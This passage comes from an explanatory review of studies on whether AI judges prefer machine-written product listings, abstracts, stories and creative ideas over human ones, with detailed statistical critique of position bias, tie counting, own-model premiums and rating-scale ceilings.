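The way the study counts ties also makes the gap look larger. The human assistants could say they had no preference, but the models had to choose. The researchers included ties in the total when they calculated how often people chose the machine's version, so each tie lowered the machine's share. In the study's 2024 version, assistants compared GPT-3.5's abstracts with human ones 249 times. They chose the machine's abstract 114 times and the human one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The study reports this as a 46% preference for the machine, although the assistants chose its abstracts more often than the human ones.

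Counting ties as half a vote for each side raises that 46% to 53%. The published figure for the same comparison is 49%, against 60% for the AI judges, so an adjustment of similar size would remove more than half of the gap. For product descriptions, most of the gap remains. Assistants chose GPT-3.5's version 94 times out of 322, with 42 ties. Splitting the ties raises GPT-3.5's share of the assistants' votes from 29% to 36%, still 30 points below its share among the AI judges.

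The two groups also answered slightly different questions. The models recommended a product to a client, while the human assistants chose the one they themselves preferred. A person who finds sales talk irritating might still think it would appeal to someone else.

Sales talk might have explained the models' preference for machine-written product descriptions. One of the two product prompts in the 2024 version asked for an advertising description attractive to buyers, and in early trials the researchers noticed that the results were overstated compared with the human descriptions. They therefore tried a second prompt that asked only for a product listing. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, GPT-4 as judge chose the advertising versions over the human ones 88% of the time and the plainer versions 87% of the time. Of the eight judges, Llama 3 70B showed the largest drop, from 89% to 79%. The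 models' preference therefore doesn't depend much on salesmanship, but people might have liked the plainer descriptions better than the overstated ones. Neither prompt limited length, so the machine descriptions could also have been longer, which would help them with any judge that rewards length.

Evidence from larger groups of people suggests that the assistants' dislike of machine product descriptions isn't universal. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people chose machine-made advertisements more often than human-made ones overall, even though they were about 21 points less likely to choose a machine's advertisement when they correctly identified its origin. Those advertisements combined text with pictures, so they are only loosely comparable to plain listings.

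Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured what real shoppers bought. In a randomised experiment, a large cross-border retail platform added machine-written text to product descriptions, and sales rose by about 2 to 3%. This was mainly because more shoppers bought something, not because they spent more per order, and returns and customer ratings did not get worse. The data can't show whether the new text informed shoppers better or just persuaded them. Because the platform added machine text to human text instead of replacing it, the experiment also can't show which of the two shoppers prefer, but it makes a general human aversion to machine listings less likely.

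If the assistants disliked machine-written descriptions more than most people do, part of the 53-point gap would come from their taste rather than the models'. But even if people in general chose GPT-4's product descriptions half the time, the AI judges would still have chosen them 39 points more often.

### How order can hide a preference

Position bias can make a model's preference for machine-written text look weaker than it is. Laurito and colleagues give an example of a model that chooses whichever text comes first 80% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it chooses based on content and picks the machine-written text 90% of the time.

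Because the model sees each pair in both orders, the machine's text comes first half the time. The choices that depend only on position therefore split evenly:

observed share = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58

The model looks nearly neutral, at 58%, although it strongly favours machine text when content decides its choice. More generally, if position decides a share *p* of choices and the model picks machine text at a rate *t* in the rest, the observed rate of machine picks is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*. Showing both orders stops position from creating a false preference, but position still pulls every result toward 50%.

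The example is extreme, but not far from what the models did. Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film summary equally often. In a reanalysis of the study's public data, Żatuchin examined the 27 sets of judgements that included the position of each option. The share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84% across these sets, with a median of 40%. Excluding those items changed the share of choices that favoured the AI's text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 42.

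A model may fall back on position when it finds two texts about equally good, much as a person says "no preference". If so, the 58% in the example accurately describes how often this model would choose the machine's text in practice, and the 90% describes only the pairs where it saw a difference. When comparing models with people, it matters most that both groups are treated alike. The study splits the models' position-driven choices evenly but counts all of the people's ties against the machine.

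### A halo effect, or a better eye for quality?

Laurito and colleagues argue that the models' preference is a mistake because the judge is choosing between products, not between descriptions, and both descriptions are of the same product. A model that consistently recommends the product with the machine-written description is treating the prose as evidence about the product. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which an appealing style makes the judge rate whatever the text describes more highly.

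The researchers accept that style can carry real information about quality, and they use the human assistants' preferences to set an upper limit on how much. They reason that any legitimate signal of quality in the machine's prose should also affect people, so any extra preference the models show is probably bias.

This argument fails if models notice real quality that people miss. The 2024 version raised that possibility, allowing that models might be "superhuman" shoppers. This seems unlikely to explain much for products, because both listings describe the same product. A clearer description could still help a buyer, and a careful listing might suggest a careful seller, but buyers can infer little about the seller from it once any seller can get polished text from a chatbot. The objection is stronger for abstracts, because the quality of the writing is part of what the judge is assessing.

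The product experiment also can't show how strong the halo effect is, in the sense of how much quality or money a model would give up for machine prose. The prompt told the model to choose even between nearly identical products, so the model had only the text to go on. A preference that settles a tie is harmless if it disappears as soon as one product is cheaper or better.

In a letter to the same journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the study had found discrimination by identity. Because the texts were unlabelled, the models might have been responding to surface features of style rather than to authorship. Yu added that human texts, especially amateur ones, could be less polished, which would justify some of the preference for AI texts. If developers train models to write effectively, the models' preferences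 might also reflect effective communication rather than prejudice.

The researchers answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). They said that most of the human texts were expert work, since sellers often hire professionals to write listings and scientists put a lot of effort into abstracts. They had used human judges because the machine texts might be better, and they defined bias as how much more strongly the models preferred the machine texts than the human judges did. They argued that if machine prose is "effective" only with machine readers, this is the risk the study was meant to investigate. They accepted that style might describe the cause, but held that a halo effect based on style is still an error and does people the same harm.

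The reply is convincing about harm, because a seller who loses a sale over an unfashionable style is harmed even if authorship played no part in the judgment. It is less convincing about quality. Sellers may often hire professionals, but that doesn't show that these 109 listings were well written. The comparison with human judges is a better answer to Yu, but it depends on the same few assistants. Both sides called for larger and more varied groups of human judges.

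The study also leaves open what kind of style the models dislike. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and that machine prose mostly lacks them. Some of the apparent bias against people in general could then be a social bias against particular groups, though the study did not test this.

### Five models with one taste

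An average across five judges doesn't show whether each model favours its own writing or all of them like the same machine texts. Because the same five models wrote and judged the texts, Żatuchin could distinguish between these patterns, using 21,828 valid choices from the study's public repository.

The results for each kind of item form a grid, with five writers down the side and five judges across the top. Each cell holds the share of pairs in which that judge chose that writer's text over the human one. Żatuchin fitted this equation to the grid:

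share for writer *i* and judge *j* = average + appeal of writer *i* + leaning of judge *j* + own-model premium (only if *i* = *j*) + error

Suppose that GPT-4's texts do 10 points better than average with every judge, and that Qwen chooses machine text 5 points more often than the average judge. If models don't favour their own texts, Qwen should choose GPT-4's texts 15 points more often than the overall average. The premium is the average amount by which the five cells where a model judges its own text exceed what this addition predicts. It should be positive if models do favour themselves.

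| Item | Own text | Other models' text | Own-model premium | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points | 0.24 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 point | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points | 0.07 |
| All three together | | | +1.9 points | 0.14 |

The *p*-values come from a permutation test. If models don't treat their own text specially, it shouldn't matter which judge counts as "self" for each writer. There are 120 ways to match five judges to five writers, and Żatuchin calculated the premium for all of them. In 17 of the 120, the pooled premium was at least as large as the real one of 1.9 points, which gives *p* = 0.14. Chance could easily produce a premium of that size. A writer's own model was also the judge that favoured it most in only 4 of 15 cases, compared with the 3 expected by chance.

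The null result is informative because the pooled test would have detected a premium of 5 points 97% of the time. The upper bound on the real premium is about 4 points, and the test could have missed a premium smaller than about 3 points.

A more common method, treating each choice as a separate piece of evidence, would have led to the opposite conclusion. When Żatuchin used it, the pooled own-model effect looked highly significant. But the cells varied much more than random sampling of choices would explain. The researchers had run one film comparison three times, with GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's summaries. The machine's share was 54%, 66% and 70%, while the number of unusable answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. Because a whole cell can shift that much between runs, thousands of individual choices provide less evidence than the same number of independent choices would.

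Position bias could also have hidden a model's preference for its own text. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than the other judges chose them, but 72% of its choices about its own text depended on the order of the options, compared with 26% for the other judges. When the choice depended on content, Llama chose its own descriptions only 2 points more often than the other judges did. Żatuchin could check four cases of models judging their own text, and on average position made no difference to the own-model result.

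The five models therefore seem to have similar preferences. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%, while people chose them 36% and 29% of the time, respectively. A preference of a few percentage points for a model's own writing cannot account for gaps that large, so the product result doesn't require models to recognise their own writing. The film result is less clear, because there the preference for a model's own writing could be as high as 12 points, as large as the whole difference between AI judges and people on GPT-4's summaries.

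Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares a business interest in whether models share one taste or each prefer their own. The data come from Laurito's team, and anyone can recalculate the results from the public counts.

### Why question answering gave a different result

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does find an own-model premium, using the same method and a similar grid. The researchers gave a model a question with two passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. The passages led to different answers, only one of which was right, and the researchers checked which passage the model's answer matched. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each read passages written by all four models.

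In the cases that make up the grid, only the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer, yet the models mostly followed the machine-written one. GPT-4 had answered all of these cases correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone, but when it read its own passage as well, it answered only 17.7% of them correctly. Unlike the product comparisons, these questions have correct answers, and the preference for machine text led the models to wrong ones.

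Żatuchin calculated an own-model premium of +0.148 for this grid. Tan and colleagues used a scale from −1 to 1, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the +0.019 from the product, paper and film data. On a scale of ordinary shares, it is about half as large. The models followed another model's passage about 72% of the time and their own about 80%, a premium of roughly 7 points. The *p*-value of 0.042 is the lowest possible with a grid of four models. Passages by models from the same family got nearly the same benefit as a model's own passages, so much of the premium may belong to the family.

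Żatuchin's explanation is that a model asked to write a background passage draws on information it has already stored. When it later follows that passage, it may do so because the facts match that information, not because it prefers its own style. Product descriptions don't raise this problem, since the model has no stored information about the item. Tan and colleagues tested whether such agreement explained the general preference for machine-written passages, and found that the preference persisted when a passage contradicted the model's stored information. Agreement therefore can't fully explain the general preference, though it could still account for the extra weight that models give to their own passages.

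Tan and colleagues traced the general preference to two features of the machine passages. The passages were closer to the wording of the question, and they were complete pieces of writing, while the search system had cut the Wikipedia text into chunks of about 100 words. A model could favour passages with these features without responding to anything distinctively machine-like in the prose.

### Newer models and competing products

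Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly on models from 2025 or 2026. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy things in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight real products with different prices and ratings, which the models could weigh alongside the descriptions.

The researchers recorded what each model bought in 200 visits. They then gave a second model one product's features and its competitors' sales figures, and told it to make the product's description more appealing to the AI buyer without inventing anything. They repeated the 200 visits with the new description, keeping the products in the same positions. The product gained an average of 2.7 points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

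These gains are meaningful in a market of eight products, but most came from a few cases. Three quarters of the product–model pairs showed no significant change, while the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover with Gemini as the buyer. Other features often mattered more. The researchers estimated that if a model would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, a star rating 0.1 higher would raise that share to between 15% and 20%. A badge marking the product as the shop's overall pick would raise it to between 20% and 43%.

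The study is only indirect evidence about own-kind preference. The seller's model tailored its text to the buyer, so the gains may come from tailoring rather than machine style. No people shopped in the same mock shop, either. But the study suggests that results from pairs of identical products overstate how often wording would decide a real purchase. It also shows that position bias persisted in newer models. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce it, and after an update Gemini switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

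Newer experiments on other kinds of text have produced conflicting results. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that AI judges preferred machine summaries to human ones, especially when the two shared little wording. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), however, AI judges agreed with people that human summaries were more informative and more faithful to their sources.

### The "gate tax" and a closed AI economy

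Laurito and colleagues describe two ways a preference like this could do economic harm. In the more conservative one, AI remains an assistant. Companies and institutions use models to sort large numbers of proposals, and the models favour proposals written with the help of other models. Anyone who wants a fair hearing then has to pay for a good model, a cost the researchers call a "gate tax". People who can't or won't pay lose opportunities, which widens existing gaps in access to technology. People who do pay are also worse off, since they spend the money only to avoid an unfair penalty.

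Some of the study's results support this scenario. GPT-4's product descriptions did much better than GPT-3.5's, so access to a stronger model would have given sellers an advantage. Other results suggest that the tax could be low. The AI judges only slightly favoured descriptions by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral on average, but the better performers included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose weights anyone can download. The shared preference that Żatuchin found also keeps the cost down, because a seller can use one machine-written text whichever model judges it, but would need a different text for each model if every model favoured its own prose.

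The researchers' second scenario is more speculative. It assumes that AI agents, or companies closely tied to proprietary models, trade for themselves, and that the best writing models are not open to the public. If these agents favour machine-written offers, they could gradually end up trading mostly with each other. A preference shared across models would make this somewhat worse, because agents from competing developers would favour one another's offers as well as their own.

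Whether such a bias would last depends partly on competition. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition biased employers eventually lose out to unbiased ones, and the same might apply to companies whose AI buyers overpay for good prose. Laurito and colleagues cite later economic models in which search costs and other frictions allow bias to persist. They also describe how small disadvantages could compound. People who lose contracts have less capital for the next venture, and business networks may form without them. Buyers could then treat their poorer record as a legitimate reason to avoid them.

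## Short stories scored by people and by models

A judge influenced by the wording of a product listing may choose the wrong product. In a short story, the writing itself is what the judge has to assess, so a preference for machine prose is harder to call a mistake, and the comparison with human readers matters more. In Chiang and Lee's 2023 study, English teachers and ChatGPT both clearly preferred human stories to GPT-2's. Two later studies had people and models judge stories by stronger machine writers.

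### Sixteen stories by students and chatbots

The smaller study, *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at culture as well as authorship. The writers were Chinese students, Dutch students, ChatGPT-3.5 and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each had to work three given sentences into the beginning, middle and end of a story of 500 to 600 words (or Chinese characters). The researchers asked about half of them for a very creative story and the rest for a common, not very creative one. They drew four stories at random from each group, two of each sort, and corrected the spelling. ChatGPT translated the English stories into Chinese and vice versa, and two of the researchers checked the translations.

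New assessors of the same four types, 30 of each, then rated all 16 stories on 6-point scales without being told who had written them. For Kimi and ChatGPT, each new chat counted as one assessor. Originality meant that most people would not have thought of the story, and appropriateness meant that it was fitting and valuable in its context. These are the preference gaps, calculated from the published averages, where a minus sign means a preference for the human stories:

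| Assessors | Originality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese students | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| Dutch students | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| Kimi | +0.10 | +0.41 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | −0.14 | +0.13 |

People rated the human stories as more original than the AI stories, while the two models' originality ratings, averaged together, were almost equal for both. The models rated the AI stories as more appropriate, and people rated the two kinds almost equally on this measure.

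The study's regression puts this in standard deviations. A match between assessor and author (person with person, or machine with machine) raised originality by 0.13 and appropriateness by 0.09. A second estimate, the interaction, shows how far this effect differed between people and models. It was 0.31 for originality and −0.23 for appropriateness. Because the researchers coded people as +0.5 and models as −0.5, half of the interaction is added for people and subtracted for models:

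| Liking for own kind's stories | Originality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.13 + 0.155 = 0.285 | 0.09 − 0.115 = −0.025 |
| Models | 0.13 − 0.155 = −0.025 | 0.09 + 0.115 = 0.205 |

Human assessors' preference for human stories and AI assessors' preference for AI stories add up to 0.26 for originality and 0.18 for appropriateness. In most crossed designs the interaction would measure this combined preference, but here the researchers coded whether the author and assessor were of the same kind, instead of whether the author was human or AI. The interaction therefore shows that the two kinds of assessor together rated the human stories as more original and the AI stories as more appropriate. Asking the writers for a creative story raised originality by 0.77, about three times the combined own-kind preference on that measure.

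The difference on originality could come from the human judges or from the models. Op 't Hof and colleagues think the models are probably poor at recognising originality, because the models' scores varied less than people's. That explanation fits ChatGPT, whose average scores for the 16 stories had no significant correlation with anyone else's, but not Kimi, whose originality scores correlated at 0.75 with the Chinese students' and 0.66 with the Dutch students'. Each model scored the other's stories higher on originality than its own. Kimi gave ChatGPT's stories 4.33 and its own 4.01, and ChatGPT gave Kimi's 4.06 and its own 3.87.

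### Why the student study is weak evidence

The study has only eight human stories, and the four by Chinese students account for the human advantage. Every group of assessors rated those four the most original. The Dutch students gave the Dutch stories 2.77, lower than Kimi's (3.28) or ChatGPT's (3.05), so they did not prefer human writing in general. The regression allows for differences between assessors but not between stories, so its small standard errors are weak evidence that another 16 stories would give the same result.

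The study also had only two AI judges, Kimi and ChatGPT, although it used 60 chats. Averaging many chats steadies a model's score but doesn't add judges. Agreement between single ratings of originality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for Kimi, against 0.15 for the Chinese students and 0.31 for the Dutch students. The 30 Kimi chats were therefore close to one judge answering 30 times. Agreement among ChatGPT's chats was only 0.09, but random variation within one model isn't a range of independent opinions. *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks* also used new ChatGPT chats as separate judges of stories, and their scores had no significant correlation with one another.

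Human ratings of appropriateness were unreliable. The Chinese students' individual ratings barely agreed (0.02), and no group's average scores correlated significantly with any other group's. The near-zero gaps in these ratings may therefore be as uninformative as text-curie-001's in Chiang and Lee's study.

Some assessors read student stories in ChatGPT's translation, which also makes the comparison less clear. Several Chinese students asked afterwards whether AI had written the stories, so a dislike of suspected machine work could have affected their ratings. The researchers ran both chatbots in May and June 2024, using the free version of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models write or judge.

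### Two hundred stories and eleven scores

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used far more stories and much newer models. The human stories were 100 chosen at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each wrote 20 stories on other prompts from the same collection.

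The AI judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, with a separate query for each dimension so that a high score for fluency could not raise the score for originality. The researchers repeated the scoring three times. They also recruited 115 people, including professors, students and people outside universities. These people gave 441 ratings on the same dimensions, or about two per story. Neither the people nor the model had any information about who or what wrote the stories.

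The study calls its result self-preference, but it tests own-kind preference, because Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories and Meta developed none of the five writers. Each pair of scores in the table gives the human stories first and the AI stories second. The last column is the judge's gap minus the readers' gap.

| Dimension | Readers' scores | Readers' gap | Judge's scores | Judge's gap | Difference |
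|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03, 3.18 | +0.15 | 4.20, 4.90 | +0.70 | +0.55 |
| Flexibility | 3.04, 3.23 | +0.19 | 4.34, 4.98 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Usefulness | 3.03, 3.12 | +0.09 | 3.53, 4.07 | +0.54 | +0.45 |
| Fluency | 3.44, 3.63 | +0.19 | 4.43, 5.00 | +0.57 | +0.38 |
| Authenticity | 3.27, 3.50 | +0.23 | 4.42, 4.97 | +0.55 | +0.32 |
| Originality | 3.13, 3.18 | +0.05 | 4.68, 5.00 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
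| Surprise | 3.20, 3.07 | −0.13 | 4.77, 4.90 | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32, 3.48 | +0.16 | 4.61, 5.00 | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Value | 2.90, 3.08 | +0.18 | 4.65, 5.00 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16, 3.27 | +0.11 | 4.90, 5.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17, 3.54 | +0.37 | 4.86, 5.00 | +0.14 | −0.23 |

These readers gave the AI stories higher average scores than the human stories on 10 of the 11 dimensions. The AI stories' lead was statistically significant on two of them, elaboration and authenticity. The researchers defined authenticity as a genuine and personal voice. The human stories scored higher only on surprise, by an amount that chance could easily produce.

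Both groups scored the AI stories higher than the human ones, and the judge did so by a wider margin, so the positive values in the last column don't come from readers favouring human authors. The AI stories may have been much better, with a bias toward human authors hiding some of the difference in the readers' scores, but these scores give no evidence of such a bias.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the readers' scores:

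- The sample leaves room for a small preference either way. Each of the readers' gaps has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 points.
- The website offered every story in English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a machine's wording. This could have hidden a liking for human prose.
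- The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and only the models had an instruction to stay between 200 and 500 words.
- The readers were not professional writers as a group, and experts might have judged differently.

The judge's gap of 0.54 on usefulness is hard to interpret. The researchers defined usefulness as whether the story was a valid response to its prompt, but the judge received only the definition and the story, not the prompt.

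### A smaller *p*-value is not a larger bias

Tutone and colleagues point out that the judge's scores for human and AI stories differed significantly on all 11 dimensions, while the readers' scores differed significantly on only two. Some of this contrast comes from how much the scores varied, rather than how far apart the averages were.

Overall creativity shows this best. The judge scored the AI stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones (*p* = 0.004), and the readers scored them 0.11 points higher (*p* = 0.569). The readers' slightly larger difference wasn't significant because they disagreed a good deal about individual stories, which left each of their averages with a standard error of 0.09. The judge gave nearly every story the same score, so its standard errors were 0.04 for the human stories and zero for the AI ones, small enough to make a difference of 0.10 points significant.

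A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. It gets smaller when the difference grows, but also when the scores vary less or are more numerous, so testing whether the judge is more biased than the readers requires comparing their two gaps directly and estimating how uncertain the difference between them is. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, that difference is more than twice its own standard error on novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity. The evidence for own-kind preference is fairly good on those four dimensions and weak or absent on the other seven.

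### The ceiling

The judge gave every AI story the maximum score on six of the dimensions, including originality and overall creativity. This limits what the difference of gaps can show.

On a scale that stops at 5, a judge's gap can't be larger than 5 minus the average score it gave the human stories. For overall creativity that average was 4.90, so the judge's gap of 0.10 was the largest possible. The readers' gap was 0.11, so the difference between the gaps couldn't have been positive, however much the judge favoured machine writing. For elaboration, the largest possible gap was 0.14 and the readers' was 0.37, so the result of −0.23 was the highest possible. These two rows therefore don't show that the judge had no bias, or that it was biased against machines.

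The ceiling affected the human stories as well. Their average of 4.90, from whole-number scores, means that about 90% or more of them also scored 5. The judge hardly distinguished between stories on overall creativity, and the entire gap comes from the few human stories that scored below 5.

The judge's gap was largest on novelty, where it had more room below the top of the scale because the human stories scored lower there than on any other dimension except usefulness. That suggests the ceiling hides some of its preference on the other dimensions, but we can't tell how much because the missing information was never recorded. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) demonstrates this loss of information with simulated exams. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the correlation between estimated and true ability among the top fifth of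 candidates fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. Changing the statistical model didn't help, since candidates who answer everything correctly have identical data.

A rating scale can also distort the difference of gaps, which is an interaction between the type of judge and the type of author. In simulated survey answers, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) added two influences together, then rounded the results to the answer categories. The rounding alone could make the two influences appear to interact. The steps on a scale may also differ in size, so a step from 4 to 5 may not equal one from 3 to 4. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), researchers largely agree that single rating questions shouldn't be analysed as if the steps were equal. The 0.55 for novelty therefore suggests that the judge leaned further than the readers, but it shouldn't be treated as an exact amount.

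### Why AI judges give so many top scores

The study's instructions may be part of the explanation. The researchers describe their scale as running from poor to excellent, but in the prompt they told the judge to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality. A competent story can show clear evidence of imagination without being excellent.

AI judges often give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate chatbot answers one at a time. The answers came in pairs, and GPT-4 had already chosen the better one in each. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B scored GPT-4's choice higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 92.6%, so Llama gave both answers the same score in about 42% of pairs. Some models averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for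 the rejected answers. The researchers' explanation is that most answers look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

How much scores cluster near the top of the scale depends on the judge and the setting. When models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave scores clustered near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), about a third of the scores on one numerical scale were top scores when the evaluation was in English, compared with 14.3% in Chinese.

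High scores can also be deserved. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges gave uniformly high scores to reference translations and summaries, which were meant to be good. All of the judges gave lower and more varied scores to the output of real systems. That explanation is less convincing for the stories, because readers rated the same AI stories near the middle of the scale.

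Girrbach and colleagues tested a partial remedy for ties, which averages the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model is 80% likely to give one story a 5 and 20% likely to give it a 4, while for another story the chances are 99% and 1%. Both stories will usually receive a 5, but their weighted averages are 4.80 and 4.99. On pairs of answers, these weighted scores matched or beat ordinary 10-point ratings, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The method depends on the model's probabilities being informative, and some judges' probabilities weren't. A finer scale also reduces ties. Llama 70B tied about 42% of pairs on a 5-point scale and 27% on a 10-point scale.

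### Surprise and creativity

A judge could favour AI stories and still rank the human stories sensibly among themselves. Tutone and colleagues checked this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on as many pairs of stories as they disagree on. The judge's correlation with the readers was 0.01 on surprise, 0.23 on overall creativity and 0.31, the highest value, on elaboration.

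Some disagreement was inevitable, because an average of two readers is a noisy measure and most of the judge's scores for surprise were 5s. But its scores for elaboration were even more crowded at the top, and those agreed best with the readers' scores. The crowding alone therefore doesn't explain the result for surprise. Detail may be easier for a model to recognise than an unexpected turn in a plot.

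The judge also seems to have used different criteria for creativity than the readers did. Readers who found a story creative tended to find it novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, showed judges a story alongside the same words in random order. All seven versions of two small open models usually picked the story when asked which text was better, but one version picked the scrambled words 87% of the time when asked which was more creative.

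The problem persists to some extent in newer and larger judges. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate 100 human and 100 GPT-3.5 texts in Persian, many only a sentence long. On originality, the models' average correlation with people was about 0.40 for both kinds of text. On overall creativity, it was 0.34 for the human texts but only 0.20 for the machine ones. This means that an AI judge in a mixed competition can be less reliable on one kind of text than on the other, even if it favours neither.

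### Does the judge favour predictable prose?

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, may help explain the judge's preference. Tutone and colleagues found that the judge gave lower scores on all 11 dimensions to stories with higher perplexity. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for creativity and surprise. One might expect the opposite, since a surprising story should contain at least some words that are hard for a model to predict.

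The pattern fits the familiarity explanation from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which models favour text that is predictable to them. However, it is unclear which Llama model produced the perplexities, because the study's results section describes them as the judge's own, while its methods section names the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

A correlation across all 200 stories could also arise without any taste for predictable prose. If AI stories are more predictable and the judge scores them higher for some other reason, higher perplexity will go with lower scores because it separates the two groups. Looking within each group can check for this. Among the AI stories, the correlation was very weakly positive, but the judge's scores for them varied so little that this is a poor test. Among the human stories, higher perplexity still tended to go with lower scores.

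But across all the stories, the human readers' scores also fell slightly as perplexity rose, most of all for effectiveness, with a correlation of −0.23. Unpredictable stories may have been worse on average, though confusing and inventive sentences both have high perplexity.

Nik Khah and Bahreini had trouble separating predictability from quality. They raised the randomness of a small model's word choices to get less predictable stories, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map showed a river that, a line later, hadn't existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories from this and another method without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs, so an AI judge that made the same choices would not have been showing a bias.

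They also tested whether the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot makes it favour predictable writing. They examined the two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as writers and judges at each stage of training. Training made the stories more predictable to an outside model, by 7 to 9% per word fragment for OLMo-2 and about 24 to 25% for Zephyr. As judges, the trained models chose the more predictable story less than one percentage point more often than the raw models did. The data don't rule out a shift of about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

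These models have 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Tutone and colleagues' judge, so a larger model could behave differently. The experiment also measured how training changed the judges' preferences, but a preference for predictable prose could already exist before that training. OLMo-2's raw model slightly favoured the more predictable story. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need stories that are hard to predict but that people rate as good.

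## New uses for a shoe and a fork: scoring the originality of ideas

An idea, such as a new use for an old shoe, is easier to separate from its telling than a short story is, so a researcher can cut the detail and see whether a judge still likes what remains. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) did this with ideas from students and GPT-4o in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*. Three automatic scorers rated GPT-4o's ideas as the most original when they scored the full answers, but not when they scored only the core ideas.

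### The Alternate Uses Task and its scorers

The Alternate Uses Task is a standard test of divergent thinking, the ability to find many solutions to one problem. People have a few minutes to think of unusual uses for a common object. In the version that produced Domanti's data, the experimenter explained that a tablecloth could also be a blanket, a child's cape or rags, then asked for as many original uses as possible for a shoe and for a fork, allowing three minutes for each.

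Psychologists usually measure four things in the answers: fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (how many different categories they cover), elaboration (how much detail they contain), and originality, which most studies focus on. At least two trained raters score the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, based on how rare the idea is among all the answers collected, how far it is from ordinary thinking, and how clever it is. Since elaboration is measured separately, describing the same idea at greater length shouldn't raise its originality score.

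Rating thousands of ideas by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. An early method, semantic distance, represents the object and the idea as vectors and calculates 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Ideas with a larger distance count as more original. For a shovel and the idea of using it to fling tennis balls for a dog, the angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the distance is 0.63.

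Newer scorers are language models that learn from human ratings. During training, the model receives people's answers and learns to predict the scores that human raters gave them. Domanti and colleagues used two scorers of this kind and one ordinary chatbot:

- OCSAI began as a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 rated answers. The version in this study runs on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and gives scores from 1 to 5.
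- CLAUS is part of a free web platform that Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025) describe in *CAP*. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from outside the GPT family, and gives scores from 0 to 1.
- GPT-4o had no special training for the task. It received the human raters' instructions and gave scores from 10 to 50.

The researchers converted the CLAUS and GPT-4o scores to a scale from 1 to 5.

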